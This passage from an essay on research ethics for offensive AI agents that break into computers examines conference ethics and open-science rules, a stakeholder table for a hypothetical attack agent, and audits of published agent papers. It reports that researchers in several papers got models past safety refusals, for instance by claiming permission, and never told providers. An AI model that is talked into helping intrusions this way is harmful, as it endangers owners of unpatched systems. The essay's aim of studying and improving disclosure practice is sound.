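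USENIX explicitly calls it unethical to foresee a bad outcome, go ahead anyway, and then advise others on how to avoid it. The rule is probably aimed at people who offer such advice instead of justifying their decision, since the same guidelines ask authors to describe harms they could not prevent and to justify proceeding. Read strictly, the rule would condemn any team that releases an agent after predicting misuse.

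### Reporting flaws when there are none to report

USENIX requires prompt disclosure because attackers may find the same flaw independently and the people responsible for the software need time to repair it. Authors who want to wait must show that waiting is better for users. They must also say whom they told and what happened as a result.

IEEE S&P is more lenient. It strongly recommends disclosure before submission but allows authors to wait until their reply to the reviewers is due. In the second cycle for 2026, papers were due by 13 November and replies by 17 February, so a vendor could have gone 96 days without hearing of a flaw that the reviewers already knew about.

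Neither rule requires anything of the university team, which has no new flaws to report. Authors who describe one new flaw in a camera that 500 people own must account for their disclosure or risk rejection. The university team can truthfully write that it found no new vulnerabilities, even though its agent might break into thousands of machines.

USENIX's reasons for the rule still apply, because somebody else could build a similar agent and defenders need time to prepare. The team should therefore warn the company behind its model before submitting the paper. It can then report the warning in the appendix, with the date and the company's answer, as it would for an ordinary flaw. But no conference in the table would reject the paper for lacking such a warning. The stakeholder analysis is the only part of USENIX's rules that really applies to the agent, and it depends on how honestly the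 authors imagine the agent's misuse.

One of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees said that vulnerability disclosure is probably the area where security researchers have the most experience, and therefore the most potential for rules. Because of that experience, a reviewer who sees that the authors have dealt with disclosure could wrongly assume that they have also dealt with the danger.

### When can the code come out?

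USENIX's open-science policy makes sharing the default, although the ethics page may lead a team to hold back its code. Authors list their artefacts (the code, data and scripts that others need to check the results) in a separate appendix and say where reviewers can find them. According to *Ethics and open science policy*, on the secartifacts site, failure to share artefacts publicly and permanently leads to rejection, even after conditional acceptance.

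USENIX accepts some reasons for withholding artefacts, including licensing restrictions, harm to the people studied, and preventing attackers from using a method "before defenses are deployed". In its call for artefacts, USENIX gives exploits for unpatched flaws as an example of what authors may withhold, but it expects them to release the rest.

The reason about defences suits an exploit, because it expires once most owners have installed the patch.

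The meaning of "defenses" is much less clear for the university team. A reviewer could argue that defenses already exist, because vendors have patched all the flaws the agent exploited in the laboratory, and that the reason therefore expired before the team submitted. The team could reply that many owners have not installed those patches and that the agent can also try other flaws. In that case, the reason may never expire, since nobody can promise that every machine the agent might attack is safe.

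A defence could also become less effective. Suppose owners install a detector that blocks 95% of the agent's attacks. At the invented rate of 10 compromises a day used earlier, 0.5 a day would remain, and the team might reasonably release its code. If a new model later helps the agent evade the detector, which then blocks only 60% of attacks, compromises would rise to 4 a day, and the team could not take the code back.

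The team's reason for withholding the code would also no longer apply if newer models could attack as well without the scaffold as with it. The team could promise in the appendix to test this every six months with the strongest open-weight models, and to release the code if the scaffold makes no real difference. That would be more useful to readers than a promise to wait for unspecified defences.

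CCS encourages authors who cannot share everything to provide partial or redacted artefacts. In the meantime, the university team could publish the set-up of its 100 test machines and the program that scores each attack, so that other researchers could test their own agents on the same targets. Showing reviewers the agent itself in confidence would have been harder under USENIX's 2026 rules, because acceptance depended on whatever authors had submitted staying publicly available.

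### The university team fills in the page

Davis, Chen and colleagues wrote *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) largely to help people meet USENIX's new requirement. They divide stakeholders into direct stakeholders, who take part in the research or deal with it themselves, and indirect stakeholders, who feel its consequences. Their general list has 13 groups, from study participants to public institutions. A study's subject mostly determines who is exposed, and its method determines how they are exposed. They advise going through the list at least twice, when choosing the project and when planning its details.

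Their closest example to an attack agent is EmNetTest, a tool some of them built to find flaws in the software that connects small devices to networks. They warn that descriptions of new flaws could reach attackers before patches are available, and that attackers could use the tool to find unknown flaws in other products. The second danger makes EmNetTest a re-pointable capability too, though a much narrower one than an agent.

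Davis and colleagues list attackers as direct stakeholders of EmNetTest in their detailed example but as indirect stakeholders in their summary of it. Attackers are hard to place because they have no part in the experiment but may use the tool more than anyone else. The company behind a model is also hard to place. It resembles the "private institutions" that Davis and colleagues class as indirect, but if the model is closed-weight, every run of the agent passes through the company's computers.

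For the university team, an analysis along these lines might look like this:

| Who | During the experiment | After publication | What the team does, and what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team itself (direct) | Little risk | Blame or legal trouble if criminals use the agent | Takes legal advice and lets junior members object to a release; some risk remains |
| The model's provider (direct) | Receives requests that look like attacks | Customers may use the method for crime | Checks the terms of service and warns the provider; attackers can switch models |
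| Makers of the software the agent broke into (direct) | No effect | More attacks on old versions, more requests for help | Tells them which known flaws worked; old versions stay in use |
| Owners and users of unpatched machines (indirect) | No effect, because the laboratory is isolated | Break-ins, probably more as models improve | Withholds prompts and code; a programmer may rebuild the agent from the paper |
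| Small clinics and others who struggle to update (indirect) | No effect | The same break-ins, with slower recovery | Helps a few of them with repairs; most get no help |
| Criminals (indirect) | No effect | Learn that the method works | Leaves out details they could copy; cannot hide the general idea |
| Other researchers (indirect) | No effect | Cannot rerun the attack | Shares the code on written conditions; some will not qualify |

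The column for the experiment is nearly empty, because almost all the possible harm comes after publication.

The team still has to justify its decisions to run the experiment and to publish the paper. For the first, it can say that the experiment exposed no outsiders and showed which old flaws an agent can already exploit. For the second, it can say that owners need the warning and that withholding the code removes most of the additional danger. It should also report the 3% success rate it measured and admit that a newer model could raise that rate a great deal. All of this fits on one page.

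Davis and colleagues' guide covers only how to identify stakeholders and leaves weighing harms to other works. Davis and colleagues also worry that ethics rules could discourage research on attacks, while hostile states and criminal gangs face no ethics review. They want reviewers to consider realistic harms to real people and not "overblown hypothetical ones". This is sensible, but asking what the agent could do with next year's model isn't overblown, and the team should answer that question in advance.

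### Do compulsory statements make people think?

One former programme chair told Hantke and colleagues that "almost anyone I've talked to hates" the mandatory page, mainly because USENIX enforced it by rejecting papers without review. Some interviewees feared that strict rules would produce empty compliance, much as complicated password rules lead people to reuse passwords. Two junior researchers described copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section.

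Other complaints were about the effort involved. Six interviewees said that some work, such as much of cryptography, does not need a long ethical discussion, and two doubted that the effort was worthwhile when few submissions had ever raised serious problems. Reviewers are also short of time, and those who concentrate on the technical content may miss an ethical problem.

But more than half of the interviewees said that writing such sections helps them reflect on their research. One had thought more about ethics for USENIX's 2025 conference than for any other, and now builds on that thinking in later papers. The extra page does not count towards the length limit, and authors whose work raises no concerns can explain that in a few sentences. Reviewers can also read the authors' reasoning instead of guessing at it.

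The best argument for the mandate came from an interviewee who said that the worst problems occur in papers whose authors "don't realize that ethics is applicable". Such authors would see no reason to write an optional section. In 2024, before any of the four conferences required an ethics section in every paper, only about 22% of their accepted papers contained ethics-related terms. A team that built an attack agent without involving human subjects or finding new flaws could easily have written one of the papers that lacked those terms.

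Hantke and colleagues interviewed only 20 people, and those who care about ethics were probably more willing to take part, so the interviews cannot show how common either view is. The interviews also do not measure whether the sections changed what anyone did. A machine-written statement can still be thoughtful. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT composed much of the first draft of their own guide, after they had settled its structure and main ideas. The danger is that a model also supplies the ideas and nobody on the team considers who might get hurt.

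Critics often object that ethics review at conferences comes too late, because the experiment is over. This is a serious problem for a study that deceived people, but less so for an attack agent, whose main danger lies in its release. If the team has kept its code private, the committee can still persuade the team not to publish it. If the team has already posted everything online, which USENIX allows during review, rejecting the paper does very little to reduce the danger.

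Hantke and colleagues recommend keeping the sections compulsory, with clearly defined exceptions. Authors could find out whether they need to write more by answering a short checklist of USENIX's questions about stakeholders, impacts, mitigations and the decision to proceed. Hantke and colleagues also want the conferences to agree on shared rules, and have started a public wiki where researchers can discuss them.

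### The rules for 2027

In USENIX's preliminary call for 2027, by contrast, the ethics appendix is "no longer mandatory", though the organisers strongly encourage one. They expect most papers to use established methods and need little ethical analysis. This would leave more time for research with new or substantial risks. Reviewers will still judge the ethics of every paper, and can ask for more information or reject it.

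The open-science appendix remains compulsory, but the rules for withholding code now suit agents better. USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason and no longer mentions deploying defences, so authors don't have to pretend that the risk will end on a particular date. They can also submit code to reviewers in confidence and say that they will not publish it. However, a team could cite adversarial risk indefinitely without checking whether it still exists.

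IEEE S&P has become stricter. For 2027, authors must fill in an ethics field when they register a paper. The organisers expect that "None" will rarely be the right answer, and anyone who gives it should explain why. Authors who present new tools, including "new modes of attack", should discuss in detail whether and how people could use them for harm. This requirement fits the university team's agent much better than any rule about vulnerabilities. AsiaCCS, a smaller conference, takes a middle course in its *Call for Papers* for 2027, asking for an ethics appendix only if the work may raise concerns or the authors are unsure.

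The university team could still submit to USENIX's second cycle, which closes on 26 January 2027. It would not have to include its stakeholder analysis, but it would have to explain why it was withholding the code. A team that released a similar agent in full would not have to explain anything unless a reviewer asked.

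## What published papers report

If the university team looks at how other researchers handled the same decision in earlier papers, it will find little guidance. Researchers have audited what authors write about ethics several times, and two of those studies are most relevant to attack agents. Sri Ramulu and colleagues reviewed a year of papers on every kind of computer security, and Happe and Cito audited 54 papers that each present an offensive agent. Most of the papers in both studies came out before conferences required everyone to include an ethics section, so they show what researchers wrote when the choice was largely theirs.

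### A year of security papers

Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined all 1,154 papers from 2024 at USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, ACM CCS and NDSS. They skimmed each paper for anything about ethics. If they found nothing, they searched it for words such as "consent", "harm" and "disclosure".

Of 1,154 papers, 839 (73%) did not discuss ethics. Of the other 315, 270 had a separate ethics section and 45 discussed ethics in the main text. The share of papers that did not discuss ethics was lowest at USENIX (66%) and highest at CCS and NDSS (79%).

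Most of the 839 papers offered proofs, system designs or ways of detecting vulnerabilities, and involved no human subjects or specific flaws. The university team's paper would fall into this group, since it has no human subjects and reports no new flaws. Leaving out ethics is reasonable for a proof but harder to defend for a detection method, because criminals want to find flaws too.

Authors discussed ethics in 102 of the 116 papers with human subjects (88%), but in only 213 of the other 1,038 (21%). The Menlo working group wanted to break the habit of considering ethics mainly when a study has human subjects, so it asked researchers to consider potential harm to anyone, including people who were not formal subjects.

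The researchers also checked which Menlo principles the papers touched on, whether or not the authors used Menlo's terms.

| What the authors discussed | Papers out of 1,154 |
|---|---|
| The Menlo Report by name | 36 |
| Anything that fits a Menlo principle | 251 |
| Beneficence: balancing harms and benefits | 159 |
| Beneficence: confidentiality | 110 |
| Respect for persons: informed consent | 89 |
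| Respect for persons: protecting vulnerable people | 11 |
| Justice: paying participants | 79 |
| Justice: fairness and equity | 18 |
| Respect for law and public interest: obeying laws | 56 |
| Vulnerability disclosure | 257 |

More authors mentioned disclosing a vulnerability than weighing harms against benefits. Security researchers have a well-known procedure for disclosure but no comparable one for deciding whether a tool is too dangerous to release. Only 18 papers mentioned fairness, 16 of them at USENIX. Most of what counted as justice was paying study participants, which has little to do with who gets an attack tool or who has to repair the damage.

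These counts are inexact. After the first 460 papers, only one person coded each paper, and the lead author checked a random 10% of the total. Sri Ramulu and colleagues also acknowledge that their categories suit studies of people and of specific flaws better than papers presenting a new tool. Someone presenting a tool might discuss its harms at length but have no reason to mention consent.

### What the interviews add

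Researchers may think carefully about ethics even if their paper has no ethics section. Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed 24 security researchers, from doctoral students to professors, and many described long discussions of ethics that did not appear in their papers. Several had dropped projects. One had wanted to reproduce sophisticated cyberattacks but did not see how to do that on a university network. Published papers don't show these decisions because abandoned projects usually go unpublished.

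The interviews also suggest why papers on technical subjects contain so little discussion of ethics. Some researchers in these fields said that ethical questions seldom arise while they design a study, and come up later, when they decide how to evaluate and present the results. If the study involves an attack agent, someone has already built it by then. Most interviewees had no formal training in ethics and had learned from supervisors and colleagues, or relied on instinct.

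Reviewers depend heavily on what authors tell them. One interviewee thought reviewers cannot determine whether research was ethical, only whether the authors addressed the issues in writing. Another asks authors to add a passage on how people could misuse their work.

Interviewees disagreed about whether a conference should publish a study that used unethical methods, since the harm has already happened and others could learn from it. There was much more agreement against publishing studies whose publication would itself cause harm, such as those that reveal confidential information. Releasing an attack agent's code is similar, so by that reasoning a committee should be stricter about it than about a past experiment that went wrong.

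Everyone in the sample had agreed to talk about ethics, so they probably care about it more than most. They worked in the United States, Japan and four European countries. Researchers the team invited from India, Hong Kong, Qatar and several other places did not reply.

### How Happe and Cito audited papers on attack agents

Happe and Cito looked for papers from 2023 to 2026 whose main contribution was an offensive agent that the researchers had run. They left out benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, programs that only write exploits, and agents that only solve ordinary capture-the-flag puzzles.

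Happe and Cito searched for papers in two ways in June 2026. A query in Scopus, a database of academic publications, returned 215 papers, of which 35 qualified. Many papers in this field appear only as preprints, which authors post online without peer review, and Scopus doesn't include most of those. Happe and Cito therefore also screened 186 papers that cite either of two early and influential ones: their own first paper on the subject, from 2023, and the one that introduced PentestGPT. This added 19 papers, for a total of 54.

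They scored each paper on eleven dimensions, which they derived from the Menlo principles and from the 2026 rules of six security conferences.

| Dimension | Menlo principle | What they found in the 54 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics statement | All four | 37 had one, 20 of them in a titled section |
| Stakeholders and their benefits | Beneficence | All named at least one; 30 named two or more |
| Weighing of impacts | Beneficence, justice | 24 gave good and bad effects; 4 weighed them and stated a decision |
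| Dual use | Respect for law and public interest | 31 recognised it, 19 of them with a concrete example |
| Effect of future models | Beneficence over time | 9 mentioned it; 2 said that harm could grow |
| Protection of the experiment | Beneficence, respect for law | 49 described at least one measure |
| Ethics review | Respect for persons | Relevant to 10; 1 mentioned a review |
| Vulnerability disclosure | Respect for law and public interest | Relevant to 1, which reported its flaws |
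| Disclosure of safeguard bypasses | Respect for law and public interest | 9 used a bypass; none reported it |
| Release conditions | Beneficence, respect for law | 21 released code; 6 printed attack prompts only; 4 withheld or restricted code for security reasons; 23 did not say |
| Advice to defenders | Beneficence, respect for law | 17 gave some; 4 gave advice specific to AI attackers |

Most of the derivation is easy to follow. Researchers cannot balance benefits and harms without knowing who receives them, so listing stakeholders belongs to beneficence. Weighing the effects on several groups also raises the question of whether one group gains at another's expense, which is a matter of justice. Ethics review protects people from being included in an experiment without their consent, so it belongs to respect for persons. Recognising dual use and reporting flaws and bypasses are ways of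 being open with the public. Protecting the laboratory, restricting the code and advising defenders all reduce harm and can also help a team comply with the law.

Happe and Cito added the dimension on future models themselves, because they could not derive it directly from any conference's rules.

Justice and respect for persons each appear under only one specific dimension. A team could therefore score well without considering small clinics that cannot test themselves, or owners who never agreed to the risk. This is a weakness of the scoring scheme, though it comes partly from the conference rules behind the scheme.

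### The laboratory and the public

About 68% of papers on attack agents include some kind of ethics statement, compared with 27% of the 2024 security conference papers. The comparison is rough because the two groups of researchers used different definitions and covered different years. Still, people who build attack agents seem to know that they owe readers some explanation.

Researchers mostly cited benefits in their explanations. In 39 papers, they pointed to the shortage of penetration testers or to making security available to more people, and in 8 they wanted to prepare defenders. Only 17 papers listed criminals or other adversaries among those affected.

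Forty-nine papers (91%) described safety measures for their experiments, such as running the agent on isolated virtual machines or having a person approve each command. Happe and Cito point out that such measures protect the laboratory and its surroundings from the agent. The measures do not protect the public after release, because a criminal who downloads the agent will not use the researchers' isolated network and can remove the approval step.

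Authors rarely discussed future models. Happe and colleagues argue that an agent's makers cannot predict its behaviour, impact or users, but authors warned in only two papers (4%) that better models would also make misuse worse. In another seven, they mentioned future models only as an improvement.

Of the 31 papers that recognised dual use, 19 (61%) came with code or printed attack prompts, compared with 8 of the other 23 (35%). The difference may be due to chance, or groups that share their work openly may write fuller papers. Either way, it does not support the idea that people who think about misuse will withhold their agents.

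### Is the gap really four to one?

Happe and Cito's main finding is that researchers recognise dual use about four times as often as they report a concrete countermeasure. Researchers recognised it in 31 papers (57%) and reported a concrete countermeasure in 8 (15%).

Four kinds of countermeasure counted as concrete: restricting the code for stated security reasons, reporting a new vulnerability, reporting a safeguard bypass, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers, such as setting up a tarpit (a trap that wastes an attacking agent's time). Four papers restricted their code, four gave specific advice, one reported vulnerabilities, and none reported a bypass. One paper did two of these, so the total is eight papers.

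Happe and Cito also calculated what they call the most charitable upper bound, which is 52 papers to 38, or 1.37 to 1. It rests on three assumptions:

- Every group that did not release its agent held it back to prevent misuse, even if the paper does not say so.
- General advice, such as hardening systems, counts as a countermeasure.
- Anyone who protected their own laboratory also recognised the danger of misuse.

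The two ratios differ so much mainly because of the first assumption, which raises the number of papers with a countermeasure from 8 to 38. In 23 of the 30 added papers, the authors wrote nothing about whether the agent was available. In the other 7, they released code or prompts together with some general advice.

Some of the 23 silent groups may have withheld their agents on purpose. Others may have had unfinished code, hoped to sell it, or never considered releasing it. Criminals can't download the agents in any of these cases for now, but a group that never decided to withhold its code has no reason to refuse the next person who asks for it.

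The third assumption is weak and uncharitable. A team may isolate its test machines only to avoid damaging the university's network. Counting isolation as recognition of misuse raises the first number from 31 to 52 and makes the gap look wider. If recognition stayed at 31 and the other two assumptions held, the ratio would be 31 to 38 and the gap would seem to disappear.

Comparing the two totals gives this odd result because some papers that reported a countermeasure did not recognise dual use. It is more informative to count how many of the 31 papers that did recognise it reported taking action, which the published subtotals make possible.

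| What counts as a countermeasure | All 54 papers | The 31 that recognised dual use |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete measures only | 8 (15%) | 7 (23%) |
| Also general advice to defenders | 18 (33%) | 16 (52%) |
| Also any agent the authors did not release | 38 (70%) | 23 (74%) |

(Happe and Cito's table gives 17 papers for the middle row, but their subtotals and percentage both imply 18.)

The middle row is probably the fairest. General advice can be good, because these agents mostly use attacks that defenders already know. Installing updates is the best protection against the university team's agent, and the audit would class that advice as generic. But telling readers to keep their systems up to date takes the authors little effort and does not make the agent any harder to misuse.

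Eight papers in the last row acknowledge that criminals could use their agent, but release the code or attack prompts anyway and give defenders no advice.

The evidence that recognising dual use leads to action is also mixed. General or specific countermeasures appeared in 52% of the papers that recognised dual use and 9% of those that did not, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. For specific countermeasures alone, the figures were 23% and 4%, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in eight if recognition made no difference.

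### Safeguard bypasses that nobody reported

In nine papers (17%), the researchers got a model to help with an attack that it would otherwise have refused. In three more, the researchers picked a model because it had weaker safeguards. None of the first nine papers mentions telling the model's provider about the bypass.

The one group that found new vulnerabilities in ordinary software did report them to the vendors. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to see bypassing a model's safeguards as a by-product of the work rather than a finding. The practice goes back to the two early papers they used for their citation search. One of these is their own first paper, which is therefore among the nine.

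Leaving this out is strange, because a bypass is one of the few parts of an agent that someone can repair. Researchers can't know what a provider has already seen, and a short email takes less time to write than a paragraph of the paper. This applies even to the many simple bypasses that the provider probably knows already, such as claiming to have permission, although another report of one of those may not help much.

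In three papers, researchers reported contacting providers about dangerous capabilities they had observed. Two of the papers, by Fang and colleagues, described agents that exploit published and previously unknown flaws. The third introduced Incalmo, a toolkit for attacking networks. These papers show that academic researchers can disclose dangerous capabilities without waiting for a formal system.

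Happe and Cito's definition of a concrete countermeasure does not include warning a provider about a capability. Including these warnings would raise the total only from 8 papers to 9, by adding Incalmo, because the two papers by Fang and colleagues already count for withholding their code. But a future audit should count the warnings, because a provider that knows about a capability can watch for it, which probably protects more people than a general reminder to harden systems.

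Ethics review was nearly as rare as reports to providers. Happe and Cito thought it might have been appropriate for nine papers whose authors did not mention any review. For four of these, their only reason was that the agent reached its practice target over the public internet, where a mistake could affect strangers. Review in such cases is a sensible precaution, since test agents broke into other people's systems in 2026.

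### Limits of the audit

The audit measures what authors reported, which can differ from what they did. A researcher might have emailed a provider about a bypass and left this out of the paper. Happe and Cito accept this limitation and say that they do not judge conduct. The limitation matters most for private warnings and ethics reviews, which leave no public trace. It matters less for released code, which anyone can look up, or for advice to defenders, which is of little use to them unless it is published.

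Happe did the main coding and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then coded the papers with the same instructions, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement. These checks should catch oversights, but they are weaker than having a second person code everything independently. Some categories also require judgment, and if another reader had moved just four papers from general to specific advice, the headline ratio would have fallen from 3.9 to 2.6.

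Happe and Cito work in the field they audited. Five of the 54 papers are by one or both of them, and they mark these in their table. They could have scored their own work too kindly, though they recorded the bypass in their first paper as unreported. They also used that paper as a starting point for the citation search, which may have favoured researchers who know their work.

Most of the papers are older than the 2026 conference rules and so did not break them. Happe and Cito treat the results as a baseline from before regulation. Most of the papers would fail the new rules. Only 20 have the titled section that USENIX and IEEE S&P required for 2026, and only 4 explicitly weigh harms against benefits and state a decision.

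### Will the new rules close the gap?

Happe and Cito predict that the gap may persist under the new rules, because authors can meet most of them by describing stakeholders and possible harms. Testing an agent in an isolated laboratory usually does not require ethics review, and an agent's makers have nothing to disclose if it finds no new flaws. Happe and Cito would prefer reviewers to ask what concrete steps prevent harm and what remaining harm the authors accept.

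Some evidence supports this view. Happe and Cito cite an earlier study of the impact statements that NeurIPS, a large AI conference, asked authors to write, and conclude that a norm alone does not get people to deal with harm. Hantke and colleagues heard about copied and machine-written ethics sections, which suggests the same.

But USENIX's 2026 rules required either mitigations or a list of the remaining harms. A team that had to write "we released the code and did nothing to prevent misuse" might well have reconsidered. The prediction is therefore more convincing for conferences that require only a discussion of ethics.

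To do better, Happe and Cito offer a checklist for papers on attack agents. It asks authors to:

1. Include a titled ethics section.
2. Identify several stakeholders and how the work affects each.
3. Weigh benefits against harms, and say why they continued the research and published it.
4. Reduce the harms, or list those that remain, both in the laboratory and after release.
5. Describe concrete ways in which criminals could misuse the agent.
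6. Explain how better models could change the analysis.
7. Involve an ethics board if the work affects people or other organisations' systems, or if the agent reaches its target over the public internet.
8. Report new vulnerabilities to vendors, and safeguard bypasses to model providers.
9. Tell defenders how to protect themselves against the agent.

The items on future models, bypasses and defenders go beyond what the conferences ask, and cover the points where the 54 papers did worst. No item deals directly with the conditions of release, although Happe and Cito write that closing the gap requires explicit rules on them. A tenth item could cover what authors released, to whom, and what would make them change their decision about release.

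Repeating the audit on papers written under the new rules could refute the prediction. The prediction would clearly be wrong if most authors who recognised dual use also reported a concrete countermeasure. If the new audit found 50 papers whose authors recognised dual use, and 25 of those papers reported a concrete countermeasure, the rise from 7 out of 31 would be hard to explain by chance. A rise to only 20 out of 50 could still be due to chance.

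Better reporting could also produce such a rise without any change in behaviour. Under USENIX's rules, the 23 groups that wrote nothing about their code would have had to explain why they were not sharing it. If they had all cited security, the number of papers with a concrete countermeasure would have risen from 8 to about 30 without any agent becoming harder to get. A good test should therefore also include checking which agents people can download and asking model providers how many bypass reports researchers have sent them.

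The rules may fail simply because they don't apply to most of these papers. Happe and Cito list only 2 of the 54 as having appeared at any of the six conferences whose rules they compared: PentestGPT at USENIX Security in 2024 and an agent called Perses at AsiaCCS in 2025. The rest came out in journals, at smaller or more general conferences, or as preprints. A group that wants to release an attack agent without answering questions about it can post the paper and the code online the same day.
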